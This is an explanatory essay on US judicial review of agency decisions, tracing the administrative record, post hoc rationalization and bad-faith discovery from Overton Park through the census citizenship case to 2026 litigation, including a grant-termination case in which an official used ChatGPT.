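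Lawyers mostly quote *Overton Park* for its sentence requiring a "strong showing" of bad faith, although that sentence had no effect on the outcome. Marshall cited no authority for the requirement, and he did not apply it because it covers officials who made findings and Volpe had made none. He told the district court something close to the opposite, that officials who leave no explanation may have to give one in person.

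The passage also changed the basis of the 1941 rule. Frankfurter had protected the Secretary from questioning because his role resembled a judge's, but Marshall made the protection depend heavily on written findings. An official could largely avoid questioning by explaining his decision when he made it.

Alternatively, Marshall wrote, Volpe could prepare findings now, though the district court would have to view them "critically" because they too would be partly post hoc. Justice Hugo Black, joined by Justice William Brennan, wanted to send the whole matter back to Volpe instead. Black thought there was "not one word" to show that the Secretary had tried to obey Congress, apart from some formulations that had come too late. Justice Harry Blackmun was more forgiving about the thin record because several officials had made the decisions over more than a decade and Congress had changed the rules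 partway through.

Peter Strauss, now an emeritus law professor at Columbia, was a lawyer in the Solicitor General's office at the time of the case. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park*, he recalls that the case moved so fast that the government had to write its brief in the two weeks around Christmas and New Year's Day. He adds that the briefs hardly mentioned the standard of judicial review, the part of the opinion that law teachers now mainly use.

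### Twenty-five days of trial

The case went back to Bailey Brown, the chief judge of the federal district court in western Tennessee, who had earlier ruled for the government based on the affidavits. The government's lawyers told him they would need at least six weeks to assemble the record. They filed it in July, more than four months after the Supreme Court's decision. Brown (1972), in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe*, explains that he let the plaintiffs take depositions to check whether the record was complete. He also let them ask officials what they had been thinking, because nobody knew whether Volpe would file findings.

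Volpe never did. He submitted another affidavit, which his lawyer said should not be treated as findings, and he gave a deposition in August. The trial in the fall took twenty-five days and produced 240 exhibits, but Brown was not persuaded. The evidence went well beyond the department's files. The zoo's director, for example, testified that traffic noise would probably make the bears mate less.

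Volpe remembered considering other routes, but Brown found the evidence "overwhelming" that he had not. Volpe's lawyers had argued that he did not need to approve the route because earlier officials had already done so, and the Solicitor General had told the Supreme Court that Volpe had approved only a design. The 1969 public hearing had also been about design. J. D. Braman, Volpe's assistant secretary for environmental matters, testified that nobody had asked him to investigate alternatives to the park route and that he had understood the question to be closed. A department lawyer supported his testimony. No document in the record indicated that Volpe had considered other routes and ruled them out. The press release announcing the approval quoted Braman as saying that there were few options, "mainly because the route of the highway had previously been determined".

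Brown concluded that Volpe had doubted whether he had the legal power to change the route, and had thought that in practice he could not. Brown did not accuse Volpe of lying, and an honest man could misremember what he had thought after nearly two years.

The trial offers some evidence about the value of each kind of proof. Brown rejected the account Volpe gave when questioned. Volpe's former subordinates gave the useful testimony, which agreed with the press release and his own lawyers' earlier arguments. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Decision on Remand Delivered in Overton Park* (1972) observed that no official would enjoy having a court use his former subordinates to refute him.

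As a fallback, the government argued that even if Volpe had applied the wrong test, the record supported the road under the right one, so the court did not need to send the decision back. The plaintiffs wanted a route along a railroad to the north, which planners had studied and rejected around 1958. That route had awkward interchanges and would disrupt drainage, but the plaintiffs' experts testified that such problems were minor or solvable. Brown agreed that, on this record, Volpe could reasonably have concluded that no route except the park was prudent, but found that he could also reasonably have concluded the opposite.

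For that reason, Brown refused to uphold the approval. If both answers were reasonable, a court that picked one would be making the Secretary's decision for him. The file contained an adequate justification for the road, but Volpe had never made the judgment the statute required. Brown did uphold the road's design, because the record showed Volpe had considered the design alternatives and applied the right standard to them.

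### The Secretary changes his mind

Volpe ordered a full review of the route, and in January 1973 he refused to approve it. He wrote that he could not find, on the record before him, that there were no prudent and feasible alternatives (statement in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Brinegar*, Celebrezze, 1974). He also relied on environmental laws and noise standards.

Tennessee complained that Volpe had not said which route would be acceptable, and Brown ordered Volpe's successor either to name one or to find that there was none. The appeals court reversed that order in 1974. Judge Anthony Celebrezze reasoned that the statute specified when the Secretary was to refuse a road through a park, and left it to the state to propose another one. *Adams Rejects I-40 Park Plan* (Porteous, 1977) reported that Secretary Brock Adams had rejected the state's plan again that year. According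 to Tennessee Magazine, the state gave up in 1981. Interstate 40 now goes around Memphis.

Volpe's reversal suggests that making an official decide a question on a record can change his answer. The evidence is fairly weak, because the Supreme Court had also read Section 4(f) more strictly than the department expected. In *Chenery*, the SEC issued the same order again after the Court sent the case back.

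### Camp v. Pitts and the fuller explanation

In March 1973, the Supreme Court made a trial like Volpe's much less likely with a short, unsigned opinion in *Camp v. Pitts*. A group had applied to open a national bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters such banks, turned them down, explaining in brief letters that the town essentially did not need another one. A federal appeals court thought this explanation inadequate and ordered the district court to hold a new trial of the facts.

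The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a judge should review the existing record rather than make a new one in court. If an agency has explained too little for its decision to be reviewed, the judge should obtain further explanation from the agency through affidavits or testimony. The Comptroller's explanation was curt, but it made the deciding reason clear, and the validity of his decision depended on that reason. If the record did not support that reason, the court should cancel the decision and send the matter back to him.

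This left much less room for the testimony that Marshall had allowed. A few sentences could now count as an explanation made at the time, so an official who had written them was no longer in Volpe's position. When the explanation was inadequate, judges increasingly sought a fuller written one from the agency rather than testimony from its officials. In *Florida Power & Light Co. v. Lorion* (1985), the Court said that a judge who cannot evaluate a decision on the record should, except in rare circumstances, send it back to the agency for more investigation or explanation.

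*Camp* was soon used in the Overton Park litigation itself. Celebrezze cited it in 1974 when he held that Volpe's refusal of the park route was clear enough to review, even though Volpe had not specified an alternative.

*Camp* can be reconciled with *Overton Park*, although Marshall rejected affidavits in the earlier case and the Court invited them in the later one. An official may use an affidavit to explain the reason he gave at the time, but not to introduce a better one. A court can enforce that distinction only if it has something from the time of the decision to compare with the affidavit, and in Volpe's case it had almost nothing.

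### Old reasons and new ones

The Supreme Court applied this distinction to a cabinet department in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, and allowed them to work. In September 2017, Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended the program in a short memorandum that relied on the Attorney General's view that it was unlawful. A district judge in Washington found her explanation inadequate and gave the department time to respond. In June 2018, Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote that she would not disturb Duke's decision. She added policy reasons, including the message that consistent enforcement of the immigration laws would send.

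Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five, said that an agency in this position can either elaborate on its original reason, without adding new ones, or make a new decision for new reasons, following whatever procedures a new decision requires. Nielsen had chosen to stand by Duke's decision, so Roberts disregarded her policy reasons, which had little to do with Duke's legal one. The Court set the decision aside because Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending benefits such as work permits, or how far people had come to rely on the program.

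Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule against post hoc rationalization is aimed at lawyers who invent reasons in court, and that Nielsen headed the department. Roberts replied that the rule serves the same purposes whoever offers the late reason. It lets the public hold an agency to what it said, and it spares litigants from having to answer reasons that keep changing. Kavanaugh's distinction is fair, and it looks formalistic to reject a memorandum that Nielsen could have relabeled as a new decision. But she wrote it during the litigation, in response to a judge's ruling, so there was the same reason as with a lawyer's argument to suspect that someone had chosen its reasons to win the case.

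The line can be hard to draw in smaller cases too. If the examiner in the hypothetical disability claim wrote that the scans fit the consultant's report better than the doctor's letter, he could presumably explain later which scans he meant and what they showed, but he could not add that the worker had missed an appointment. If he said the letter was also three years old, a court would have to decide whether that was part of his original comparison or a new reason.

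### Who puts the record together

The agency under review initially decides what the court will see. Its staff and lawyers usually assemble the record after somebody sues, and an official certifies it. Courts also apply the presumption of regularity to the record and assume that it is complete.

The record should contain more than the papers that reached the decision-maker's desk. In *Thompson v. Department of Labor* (1989), the Ninth Circuit described it as everything the agency's decision-makers considered directly or indirectly, including evidence against the agency's position. This covers material that only subordinates studied. The record in the trial before Judge Brown contained the 1950s planning work, including the study that rejected the railroad route. Brown relied on that study in deciding what Volpe could reasonably have believed, although he had found that Volpe considered no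 alternative routes.

Agencies usually leave drafts, internal emails and staff recommendations out of the record. The deliberative process privilege protects such documents if officials wrote them before the decision and as part of reaching it. Its main purpose is to keep advice candid. It does not generally cover facts that a judge can separate from the advice, or a document that states or explains the final decision. A court can override the privilege if a litigant's need for the document is strong enough.

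The privilege can keep important documents secret. *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) concerned a public records request for draft opinions in which wildlife officials concluded that a rule proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would jeopardize protected species. The EPA changed its rule, and the officials never adopted the drafts as final. The Supreme Court held that the government could withhold the drafts, even though they turned out to be the officials' last opinions on the earlier proposal.

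In ordinary litigation, a party that claims a privilege lists the documents it is withholding so that the other side can object and a judge can check the claim. Some courts do not require an agency to provide such a list when it compiles an administrative record. The D.C. Circuit held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that deliberative documents are not part of the record, so the agency need not list them unless the challenger shows bad faith or improper behavior. The Ninth Circuit took a similar position in *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (2024).

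The argument for this practice follows from *Chenery*. If a court judges only the agency's stated reason, it does not need to know what the staff said along the way. But the APA refers to the "whole record", and an expert's memorandum telling the Secretary that his evidence is wrong bears on whether the stated reason is sound. Wallace disregarded a memorandum of roughly this kind in the *Morgan* litigation, and the market agencies' lawyers questioned him about it. Under the modern practice, they might never have learned of it.

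A challenger who thinks documents are missing can ask the judge to order the agency to complete the record. The record is presumed complete, and in the Tenth Circuit he needs clear evidence to overcome that presumption, according to *Bar MK Ranches v. Yuetter* (1993). Judges generally want him to identify particular documents and explain why he believes the officials considered them. He should succeed if the decision cites a study that the record omits, but probably won't if he merely suspects that more emails exist.

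Asking to supplement the record is different because it means adding material the agency never considered. Courts allow this for a few limited purposes, such as explaining a technical subject or showing that the agency overlooked an important factor. Much of the expert testimony at Brown's trial was of this kind.

The record that the Department of Homeland Security filed in the California DACA litigation was only 256 pages long, all of it already public and most of it court opinions. Judge Alsup ordered the department to add the other material that Duke and her advisers had considered, and the Ninth Circuit refused to block his order. In December 2017, the Supreme Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's ruling, holding that Alsup should first have dealt with the government's argument that courts could not review the decision at all. He ruled against the department the next month without the extra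 documents.

### What a record can show

Agencies write their explanations knowing that a court may read them. The Department of Transportation ordered formal findings for roads using parkland in October 1970, five months before *Overton Park*, so the Federal Highway Administration's *Section 4(f) Tutorial* gives the case a little too much credit for leading the agency to document these decisions in a written evaluation. The ruling did give agencies an incentive to put their reasons in writing, though. The Environmental Law Reporter's 1972 comment expected the practice to become common because it would spare officials from testifying, but warned that the incentive would be almost worthless if courts accepted pro forma explanations.

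Suppose that in November 1969 Volpe's staff had drafted two pages stating that he had considered the railroad route and rejected it as imprudent, and that he had signed them without reading them. He would have given the alternatives no more thought than he really did. But the plaintiffs would have needed a strong showing of bad faith before they could question anyone about his thinking, and Braman might never have testified. Brown believed the record could reasonably support the conclusion that the railroad route was imprudent. If the two pages had also stated the correct legal test, Tennessee would quite possibly have built the road.

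A record is therefore much better evidence of whether a decision was justified than of why the official made it. It can show what information the agency had, what objections people raised, and whether the stated reason fits the evidence. A critic can check all of this without trusting the agency. The record can sometimes also show that a stated reason is false. Brown drew a sensible inference from the absence of any document about alternative routes, since a department that had compared routes would have left some trace. Such inferences get weaker as agencies learn which documents a court will look for.

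Still, a false record is hard to build for a large decision. Many people contribute to the record, outsiders hold some of the same data, and after *Regents* the agency cannot switch to a better reason when the first one fails. Even an insincere agency is limited to decisions it can defend with the evidence it has. This protects the public, though it does little for someone who complains that the official had already made up his mind.

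Other influences on a decision may never enter the record. In the early 1990s, Strauss spent a week in Memphis reading newspaper accounts of the highway dispute and interviewing the plaintiffs' lawyers. He learned that the road's opponents had won many changes to the plans in a long political fight, though not a different route. When the planning began, Black residents could use parts of Overton Park only on Tuesdays, and planners had routed the city's ring roads largely through Black neighborhoods. The Supreme Court knew about neither the political fight nor the ring roads' effect on those neighborhoods. The only open discussion of race that Strauss recalls from the later stages was an argument that an alternative route would harm a stable mixed-race community.

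## Evidence of bad faith: when courts look behind the stated reason

A challenger who suspects that an official's real reason is missing from the record has to persuade a judge to allow more evidence. Lawyers can make three different requests, which are easy to confuse, partly because a judge may grant all three in one order.

A party can ask to complete the record or to supplement it. Completing it means adding particular documents that officials considered but did not file. The 1950s railroad study would have been one of these if the Department of Transportation had left it out. Supplementing the record means adding, for a limited purpose, material the agency never had, such as the zoo director's opinion about the bears.

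Extra-record discovery lets a challenger seek evidence it lacks by demanding documents and questioning officials under oath. To use discovery to learn what officials were thinking, the challenger must first make the strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior that Justice Marshall described in *Overton Park*.

These requests challenge different parts of the presumption of regularity. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets it Right* (2025) points out that courts applying the presumption assume that the agency followed a regular process and that its factual statements are accurate, but not that its decision is lawful or reasonable. These assumptions protect the completeness of the record and officials' motives from inquiry.

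### The citizenship question

In March 2018, Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross announced in a memo that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship, which no census had done since 1950. He wrote that the Department of Justice had requested the question to get more detailed figures on voting-age citizens, which would help it enforce the Voting Rights Act's protections for minority voters. Officials at the Census Bureau, which is part of Ross's department, had recommended using existing government records instead. They predicted that the question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by about 5 percent.

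Eighteen states, several cities and a number of private groups sued. As the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) recounts, the Commerce Department filed its record in June 2018, including the Justice Department's December 2017 letter requesting the question. Soon after, at the Justice Department's urging, it added a new memo from Ross. He wrote that he had begun considering the question in early 2017. He also wrote that he had asked whether the Justice Department would support it and, if so, request it, which meant that the request he had given as his reason came after his own inquiry.

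On July 3, Jesse Furman, the trial judge in Manhattan, ordered the department to complete the record and allowed extra-record discovery. His later opinion in *State Of New York et al v. United States Department of Commerce* (Furman, 2018) listed four reasons for allowing the discovery. Ross had decided to add the question before he approached the Justice Department. He had overruled senior career staff at the Census Bureau. The Bureau appeared to have departed significantly from its normal procedure for adding questions. The challengers had also made a preliminary case that the voting-rights reason was a pretext.

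Furman gave most weight to indications that Ross had falsely explained his decision, both in the March memo and in sworn testimony to Congress. Furman wrote that if all this was not enough, it was hard to know what would be, short of a confession by the head of the agency, which would make discovery unnecessary.

He kept the discovery fairly narrow. The challengers could take ten depositions. They could seek evidence from outside the two departments only if the parties agreed or he gave permission. He later upheld some of the government's claims of privilege and refused to let the challengers seek documents from Kris Kobach, then Kansas's secretary of state.

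The parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages to the record, including emails between Ross's staff and other officials. Furman also ordered depositions of Ross and of John Gore, the acting head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. In October, the Supreme Court refused to block Gore's deposition or the other discovery, but it put Ross's deposition on hold, and he never gave one. Furman held a trial in November and ruled for the challengers in January 2019. He found that the evidence did not support Ross's decision, that the stated reason was a pretext, and that Ross had violated the Census Act.

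### Why a premature order did not spoil the evidence

When the case reached the Supreme Court, Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the government that Furman should not have allowed discovery in July 2018. He wrote that the evidence at that point justified, at most, an order to complete the record. The strong-showing test is therefore demanding, since Ross's second memo and the other circumstances Furman had listed were not yet enough to let the challengers question officials.

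But the government had not disputed Furman's finding that the record was incomplete, and it had agreed to the added pages. Those pages showed that the Voting Rights Act had played an insignificant role in the decision. Roberts reasoned that this material should have been part of the record from the start and that it largely justified the discovery that had taken place, which did not include a deposition of Ross. He therefore considered all the evidence, including the testimony.

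One can object that Furman's order for depositions was right only in hindsight. But if Roberts had excluded the testimony, the department would have benefited from filing an incomplete record, since Furman could have properly ordered the same depositions once he had read the emails. The testimony may not have changed the result, because Furman also found that the added pages proved pretext on their own.

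This gives judges a workable procedure, in which they have the agency complete the record, look there for signs of bad faith, and allow questioning only if they find them. The outcome then depends heavily on what counts as the complete record. Roberts described the 12,000 pages as internal deliberative materials. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Oceana v. Ross*, an agency can leave such documents out without listing them, unless the challenger has already shown bad faith. If the census challengers had sued in Washington and the government had refused to agree to the additions, they might never have seen the emails that proved their case.

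### A reasonable decision with a contrived reason

Roberts first upheld Ross's decision under ordinary record-based review. A citizenship question would have reduced the number of people whose citizenship the Census Bureau had to estimate from about 35 million to 13.8 million, though some people would have answered it wrongly. The Bureau could not determine which method would produce worse errors, and Roberts held that Ross could reasonably choose between them.

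He then held that Ross's explanation was contrived. Ross had begun working to reinstate the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that period suggested he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get a request for the data from the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When they did not supply one, he asked staff whether Ross could act without a request.

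The Civil Rights Division expressed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General directly. Its letter drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff and advisers. The Justice Department then turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data, which suggested to Roberts that the department did not much want the data.

Roberts did not think it improper for a new Secretary to arrive with a policy in mind, seek support from other agencies, or have lawyers work out a legal basis for it. Agencies often have unstated political reasons, and a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. But in this case the only stated reason did not explain what the officials had done. Roberts wrote that courts require explanations so that judges and the public can examine genuine reasons, and that accepting a contrived one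 "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise". Quoting an earlier appeals court opinion, he added that judges who defer to an agency still need not be more naive than ordinary citizens.

Roberts was the only justice in both five-to-four majorities, the one that found the decision reasonable and the one that found its explanation contrived. The case is therefore unusually clear evidence that a record can justify a decision without revealing the motive for it.

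Even so, the courts never established Ross's real reason. Thousands of internal documents and several depositions were enough to discredit his stated reason, but Furman concluded only that Ross had acted for reasons "unknown but unrelated" to voting rights.

The remedy was a remand, and Roberts said he was not holding the decision itself invalid. Ross could in principle have tried again with a better explanation, but the forms had to go to the printer. The administration gave up in July 2019, and the 2020 census did not ask about citizenship.

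### The dissents

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, objected that the Supreme Court had never invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. In his view, pretext could matter under the APA only if the stated reason had played no part in the decision. He argued that the evidence showed at most that Ross had other reasons too, and that the presumption of regularity required judges to give Ross the benefit of any doubt.

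Thomas pointed to facts that fit his account. Gore had drafted the Justice Department's letter, and five other lawyers there had reviewed it, including the head of the voting section. Ross had at first favored simply adding the question, but after hearing from the Census Bureau, he combined it with the government records that the Bureau preferred. Thomas wrote that a distrustful judge could pin such facts to a corkboard and connect them with string to make a conspiracy.

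He also expected opponents of other policies to copy the tactic. His example was the Federal Communications Commission's 2015 decision to regulate internet providers more strictly. A dissenting commissioner had said the agency changed its mind only because President Obama had told it to.

Thomas has a point about what Ross believed, since an official can look for a justification, find one, and sincerely accept it. The majority did not show that Ross thought the data would be useless for enforcing the Voting Rights Act. But Ross presented his decision as a response to another department's request, when his staff had spent much of 2017 trying to obtain such a request. That account was misleading whatever he thought of the data. Thomas's test would also protect nearly every official because, as he acknowledged, a record will "rarely, if ever" contain enough evidence to show that a stated reason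 played no part.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four justices who agreed with Roberts about pretext, would also have found the decision unreasonable on the record. He thought the evidence indicated that asking the question would make both the citizenship data and the population count less accurate. On his view, the challengers could have won without anyone examining Ross's motives. Justice Samuel Alito argued that courts could not review Ross's choice under the APA at all.

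### The transcripts a court would not read

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (1986), a federal appeals court declined to read transcripts of officials deliberating. The case concerned the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which stands near an earthquake fault on the California coast. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had decided that it did not need to consider, in the licensing hearings, how an earthquake might complicate the response to a nuclear accident. Local opponents asked the court to add to the record transcripts of a closed meeting at which the commissioners had discussed the issue, arguing that they showed bad faith.

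Transcripts existed because the Government in the Sunshine Act generally requires commissions of this kind to record meetings they close to the public. The full Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in a divided decision, refused to consider them. Judge Robert Bork compared the meeting to judges discussing a case in private, much as Justice Frankfurter had compared Wallace to a judge in 1941. Bork required the opponents to show bad faith from some other source before the court would read the transcripts.

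Several of the usual reasons for not questioning officials had little force here. The transcripts recorded what the commissioners had said at the time, so nobody would have had to take time away from their duties to testify or rely on memory. Bork's decision depended mostly on respect for the agency and on protecting candor, since commissioners who expect judges to read their discussions may speak less freely or settle the question privately before the meeting.

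Those are serious concerns, but the ruling has a drawback. If the best evidence of bad faith is in the transcripts, a challenger has to prove bad faith with weaker evidence before a judge will read them. The ruling therefore gives the most protection to officials who are frank only in private. A judge could have limited the damage to candor by reading the transcripts privately and releasing only passages that revealed misconduct, although the commissioners would still have known that a judge might read everything they said.

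The census decision does not fit comfortably with Bork's ruling, because Roberts relied on internal deliberations to decide that discovery into officials' thinking was justified. The cases are formally consistent, since the government agreed to put the Commerce documents in the record and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not agree to add its transcripts. But it would be odd if a court's power to recognize bad faith depended on whether the agency agreed to file the proof. A language model's written reasoning, if an agency stores it, is a somewhat similar record, because it is made at the time of the decision and can be read without questioning anyone. Courts may well have to decide whether Bork's approach applies to it.

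### When the purpose itself is illegal

In constitutional challenges, an official's purpose is often part of the legal question. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated low- and moderate-income housing. The Supreme Court held that the refusal did not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection merely because it affected one race more heavily. The developer had to prove that discrimination was a motivating factor, though not necessarily the only one. Even then, the village could defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision without that factor.

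Applying that rule requires a court to consider motive, so the justices described where evidence of motive might come from. A judge can look at how much a decision burdens one group, the history behind it, the events leading up to it, and any departure from normal procedure or from the factors officials usually consider important. Minutes, reports and statements made at the time may be especially useful. In extraordinary cases officials might have to testify about their purpose, though privilege will often prevent it.

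Most of these sources require no testimony from the officials who decided, so courts can inquire further into motive in constitutional cases and still respect *Morgan*'s caution about questioning officials. In *Arlington Heights*, the trial judge let the developer's side question board members about the information available to them when they voted, but not about their motives. The Supreme Court saw no abuse of discretion in that limit. The developer lost its constitutional claim because it had not proved a discriminatory purpose.

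The census challengers used both routes. They proved under the APA that the voting-rights reason was a pretext, but Furman rejected their equal protection claim because they had not shown that discriminatory animus motivated Ross. The equal protection claim required proof of a discriminatory motive, and showing that the stated reason was a pretext did not establish what the real reason was.

The rules on discovery can also differ for constitutional claims. *Administrative Records After Department of Commerce v. New York* (Gavoor and Platt, 2020) describes a 2019 ruling in Baltimore's suit against the Trump administration. The judge held that equal protection principles, not the APA, determined whether the city could have discovery on its constitutional claim. In his census dissent, Thomas also treated claims that officials had acted from an unlawful bias, such as religious discrimination,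 as a separate matter.

### How often the exception succeeds

Before 2019 the Supreme Court had never found the *Overton Park* exception satisfied, though lower courts had been somewhat more willing to do so. Furman cited rulings from 1982, 2006 and 2017 in which judges had allowed discovery on showings he considered much weaker than the one before him. *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*, an essay in the online law and policy journal Just Security, calls it historically rare for courts to let challengers use outside evidence to prove pretext, but gives no rate.

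A list of successful requests doesn't show how often challengers succeed, because it leaves out the requests judges denied and the challengers who never asked. Quoting the census decision does not guarantee success. In a 2021 case brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, a federal judge in Washington repeated its line about naiveté but still held that the group had not overcome the presumption of regularity.

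Gavoor and Platt think the exception should not exist. The APA requires courts to review "the whole record" and does not mention bad faith. The parties in *Overton Park* had not briefed such an exception. Gavoor and Platt would let judges order an agency to complete its record, but generally not to supplement it, and they count discovery based on bad faith as supplementation. They rely on *Vermont Yankee* (1978), in which the Supreme Court stopped judges from making agencies follow procedures that statutes do not require.

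That argument is reasonable, but *Vermont Yankee* is an imperfect fit. The case limits the procedures that judges can make an agency follow when it decides, whereas discovery helps a judge find out whether the agency has told the court the truth about its decision. In a 2008 article that Furman quotes, James Saul answers that courts accept the agency's record because they trust the agency, and that evidence of bad faith removes that reason to assume the record is complete.

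They also worry about circularity. A challenger might offer thin evidence of pretext as proof of bad faith, obtain discovery, and use the results to prove the pretext. Some of this is unavoidable, because the preliminary showing and the final one concern the same facts. Police likewise need some evidence of a crime before a judge lets them search for more. The danger is that judges will accept too little at the start. Roberts tried to prevent that by calling Furman's order premature, but Gavoor and Platt fairly complain that he never identified which of the 12,000 pages supplied the strong showing. His opinion therefore gives lower court judges little help in deciding how much evidence is enough.

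Appeals may also come too late to correct a judge who allows discovery too freely. To stop discovery beforehand, the government usually has to ask a higher court for mandamus, an extraordinary order directed at the trial judge. If it waits until the case ends, the officials will already have testified, and an appeals court will overturn the discovery ruling only for an abuse of discretion.

In the census case, the two positions differed little in practice. Gavoor and Platt accept completion of the record and do not object to additions the parties agree on, and Furman found that the added pages proved pretext without depositions. Gavoor and Platt's rule would matter more when officials had been careful about what they put in writing.

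### The presumption in 2025 and 2026

Judges have become much readier to doubt the federal government since President Trump's second term began in January 2025. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) tracks these cases under three headings. Its totals rose quickly in the fall of 2025:

| Date of edition | Concerns about noncompliance with court orders | Distrust of government information | Findings of arbitrary and capricious action |
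|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2025 | 16 cases | Over 35 | 52 |
| October 15, 2025 | 20 | Over 40 | 58 |
| November 20, 2025 | 26 | Over 60 | 68 |

By March 2026, Just Security had identified 90 cases in which judges expressed distrust of the government's factual statements.

These figures measure something broader than the *Overton Park* exception. The middle column includes misleading affidavits in criminal cases and inaccurate accounts of immigration arrests, and some disputes appear in more than one column. The November edition listed 22 numbered entries under pretext and retaliatory motives, not counting a final entry for habeas cases, in which people challenge their detention. Four of the 22 were challenges to executive orders against law firms, which concern unconstitutional purpose rather than an agency's record. The study also doesn't adjust for the total number of suits against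 the government, so part of the rise may reflect an increase in suits.

Courts are still willing to look behind stated reasons, as in *New York v. McMahon*, a case about mass layoffs at the Department of Education. The government said it wanted to make the department more efficient, but officials had said publicly that the layoffs were meant to shut it down. A federal judge in Massachusetts ordered the department to complete the record, supplement it with decision-making materials, and submit to narrow extra-record discovery about the real reason. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* dates the discovery ruling to February 2026 and notes that the judge invoked the census decision's line about naiveté.

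The change may be due as much to the evidence as to the judges. According to Just Security, officials used to avoid announcing improper motives, which made bad faith hard to show. Senior members of this administration, including the president, have often explained their aims openly, while the agencies carrying out the policies gave bland technical reasons. Challengers could then use speeches and interviews to make the strong showing of bad faith, without evidence from inside the agency. If so, the exception could again become difficult to use once officials learn to say less.

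The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Trump v. Cook* in June 2026. The justices voted five to four to block Trump's attempt to dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Expert* (2026). By statute, he could remove her only for cause. Solicitor General John Sauer argued that the presumption of regularity should protect Trump's stated reason. Roberts, writing for the majority, repeated the line about naiveté and said that courts must ask whether the alleged cause truly implied unfitness for the job or the removal was an effort to install someone more congenial.

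It is unclear how far this extends. Just Security favors reading the opinion as allowing courts to examine a president's motives, but acknowledges a narrower reading, in which the Court only set a high standard for "cause" and required judges to check that the facts met it. The Heritage Foundation's critical statement quotes the majority as holding that Trump had denied Cook procedural protections required by statute, which gives the narrower reading some support. Thomas again disagreed, citing a 1926 precedent that he read as requiring courts to presume the president's reasons valid. Adrian Vermeule, a conservative law professor, criticized the Court for, in his view, casually endorsing pretext review of the president.

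The justices have also repeatedly granted the administration temporary relief from lower court orders, including in cases where challengers said it was acting irregularly. A ruling that a stated reason is a sham can therefore have little immediate effect if a higher court lets the policy continue during the appeal.

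## Prompts, outputs and depositions in one case: the humanities grants

In March 2025, a government employee named Justin Fox used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. The scholars who sued over the cancellations obtained his question, ChatGPT's answers and his sworn testimony. The judge could therefore compare the answers with Fox's own account.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and public programs. By statute its chair awards the grants, normally after a council of private citizens makes a recommendation. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees received letters ending grants together worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, calls this the largest mass termination in the agency's history. Adam Wolfson, who had worked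 there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of earlier terminations, which involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

The letters bore the name of Michael McDonald, the acting chair. One version told grantees that the NEH was "repurposing its funding allocations in a new direction" to further the President's agenda. It also said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with its terms. It did not mention ChatGPT or explain how the grant had been chosen for termination.

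### Twenty-seven documents

The American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations sued on May 1, 2025. The Authors Guild and several individual grantees followed on May 12. The plaintiffs claimed that the government had ended the grants because of the views the projects expressed, and that the real decision-makers came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which had no legal power over NEH grants. President Trump had set up DOGE in January to cut spending.

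Colleen McMahon, a federal district judge in Manhattan, combined the cases and temporarily blocked the terminations. She thought the plaintiffs would probably win on their free speech claim but had not yet shown that they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority.

The government then filed 27 documents as the administrative record, all from the NEH. None identified the criteria for choosing grants or the people who had applied them, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI.

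McMahon describes the discovery that followed in her February ruling, *Opinion and Order* (2026). At a conference on September 25, she allowed discovery, and four days later the plaintiffs demanded documents, written answers and four depositions. In December, after more disputes, she found that the record was incomplete and that the government had not made a good-faith review of the files of everyone involved. She ordered it to search properly, produce the documents by January 16, and make four officials available for questioning by January 30.

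The government produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence in the case that anyone had used ChatGPT. Nate Cavanaugh, who led the DOGE team, was then deposed on January 23, and Fox, Wolfson and McDonald were deposed between January 28 and 30 (American Council of Learned Societies, 2026).

### How the court reached the officials' reasons

McMahon's accounts of these rulings start from the APA's phrase "the whole record" and do not rely on the strong showing of bad faith that *Overton Park* requires. The 27 documents left out the material behind the choice of grants, so she ordered the government to add it and allowed discovery to find it. She called this supplementing the record, though other courts would call most of it completing the record.

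That explains the search for documents better than it explains the depositions. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked Fox why particular grants counted as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and whether he agreed with ChatGPT's answers. Those questions concern an official's thinking, which the 1941 *Morgan* decision was supposed to protect.

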